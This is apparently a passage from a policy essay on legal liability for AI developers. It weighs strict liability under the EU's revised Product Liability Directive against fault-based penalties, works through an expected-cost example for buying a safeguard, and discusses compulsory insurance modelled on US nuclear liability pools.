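A law can avoid many of these difficulties by making the developer's state of mind irrelevant. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if it was honest and careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, comes close to this for software, including AI. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective.

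Rules that punish only knowing falsehood give companies a reason to avoid finding out the truth. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. The expected harm it prevents is:

(0.01 − 0.004) × $5 billion = $30 million

A developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would save money by buying the safeguard. If it had to pay only when someone proved it had lied, and the chance of proof was one in ten, the safeguard would save it only $3 million in expected damages. Going without the safeguard would then be cheaper, and not investigating whether it was needed would be cheaper still.

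The best argument for punishing only knowing falsehood is that it protects honest disclosure. Engineers will publish less if any sincere error can lead to a large fine. This is a strong objection to strict liability for inaccurate statements, but a weaker one to strict liability for injuries, because a developer that says nothing still has to pay for the injuries. Strict liability for injuries may give the developer more reason to hide evidence that its model caused them, though.

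Strict liability for harm also leaves a lie unpunished until somebody gets hurt. A sensible law would therefore make developers compensate injured people regardless of what the developers knew, and reserve fines and personal penalties for those who lied or ignored clear warnings. A developer that made an honest mistake in a safety report would have to correct it promptly, and would lose its protection from those penalties if it knowingly left the error in place.

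No developer can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Compulsory insurance would help cover such losses and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. American nuclear plant operators must carry liability insurance and contribute to an industry pool after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability beyond that, leaving the largest losses to the government or the victims.

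AI insurers have few past disasters to base premiums on, and some want to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that win government contracts to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

Insurance can also make the developer's state of mind an issue again. California law does not allow insurers to cover losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, so an insurer facing a billion-dollar claim would have good reason to search the developer's emails for proof of wilful misconduct. A compulsory scheme could require the insurer to pay victims before that dispute is settled, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer.
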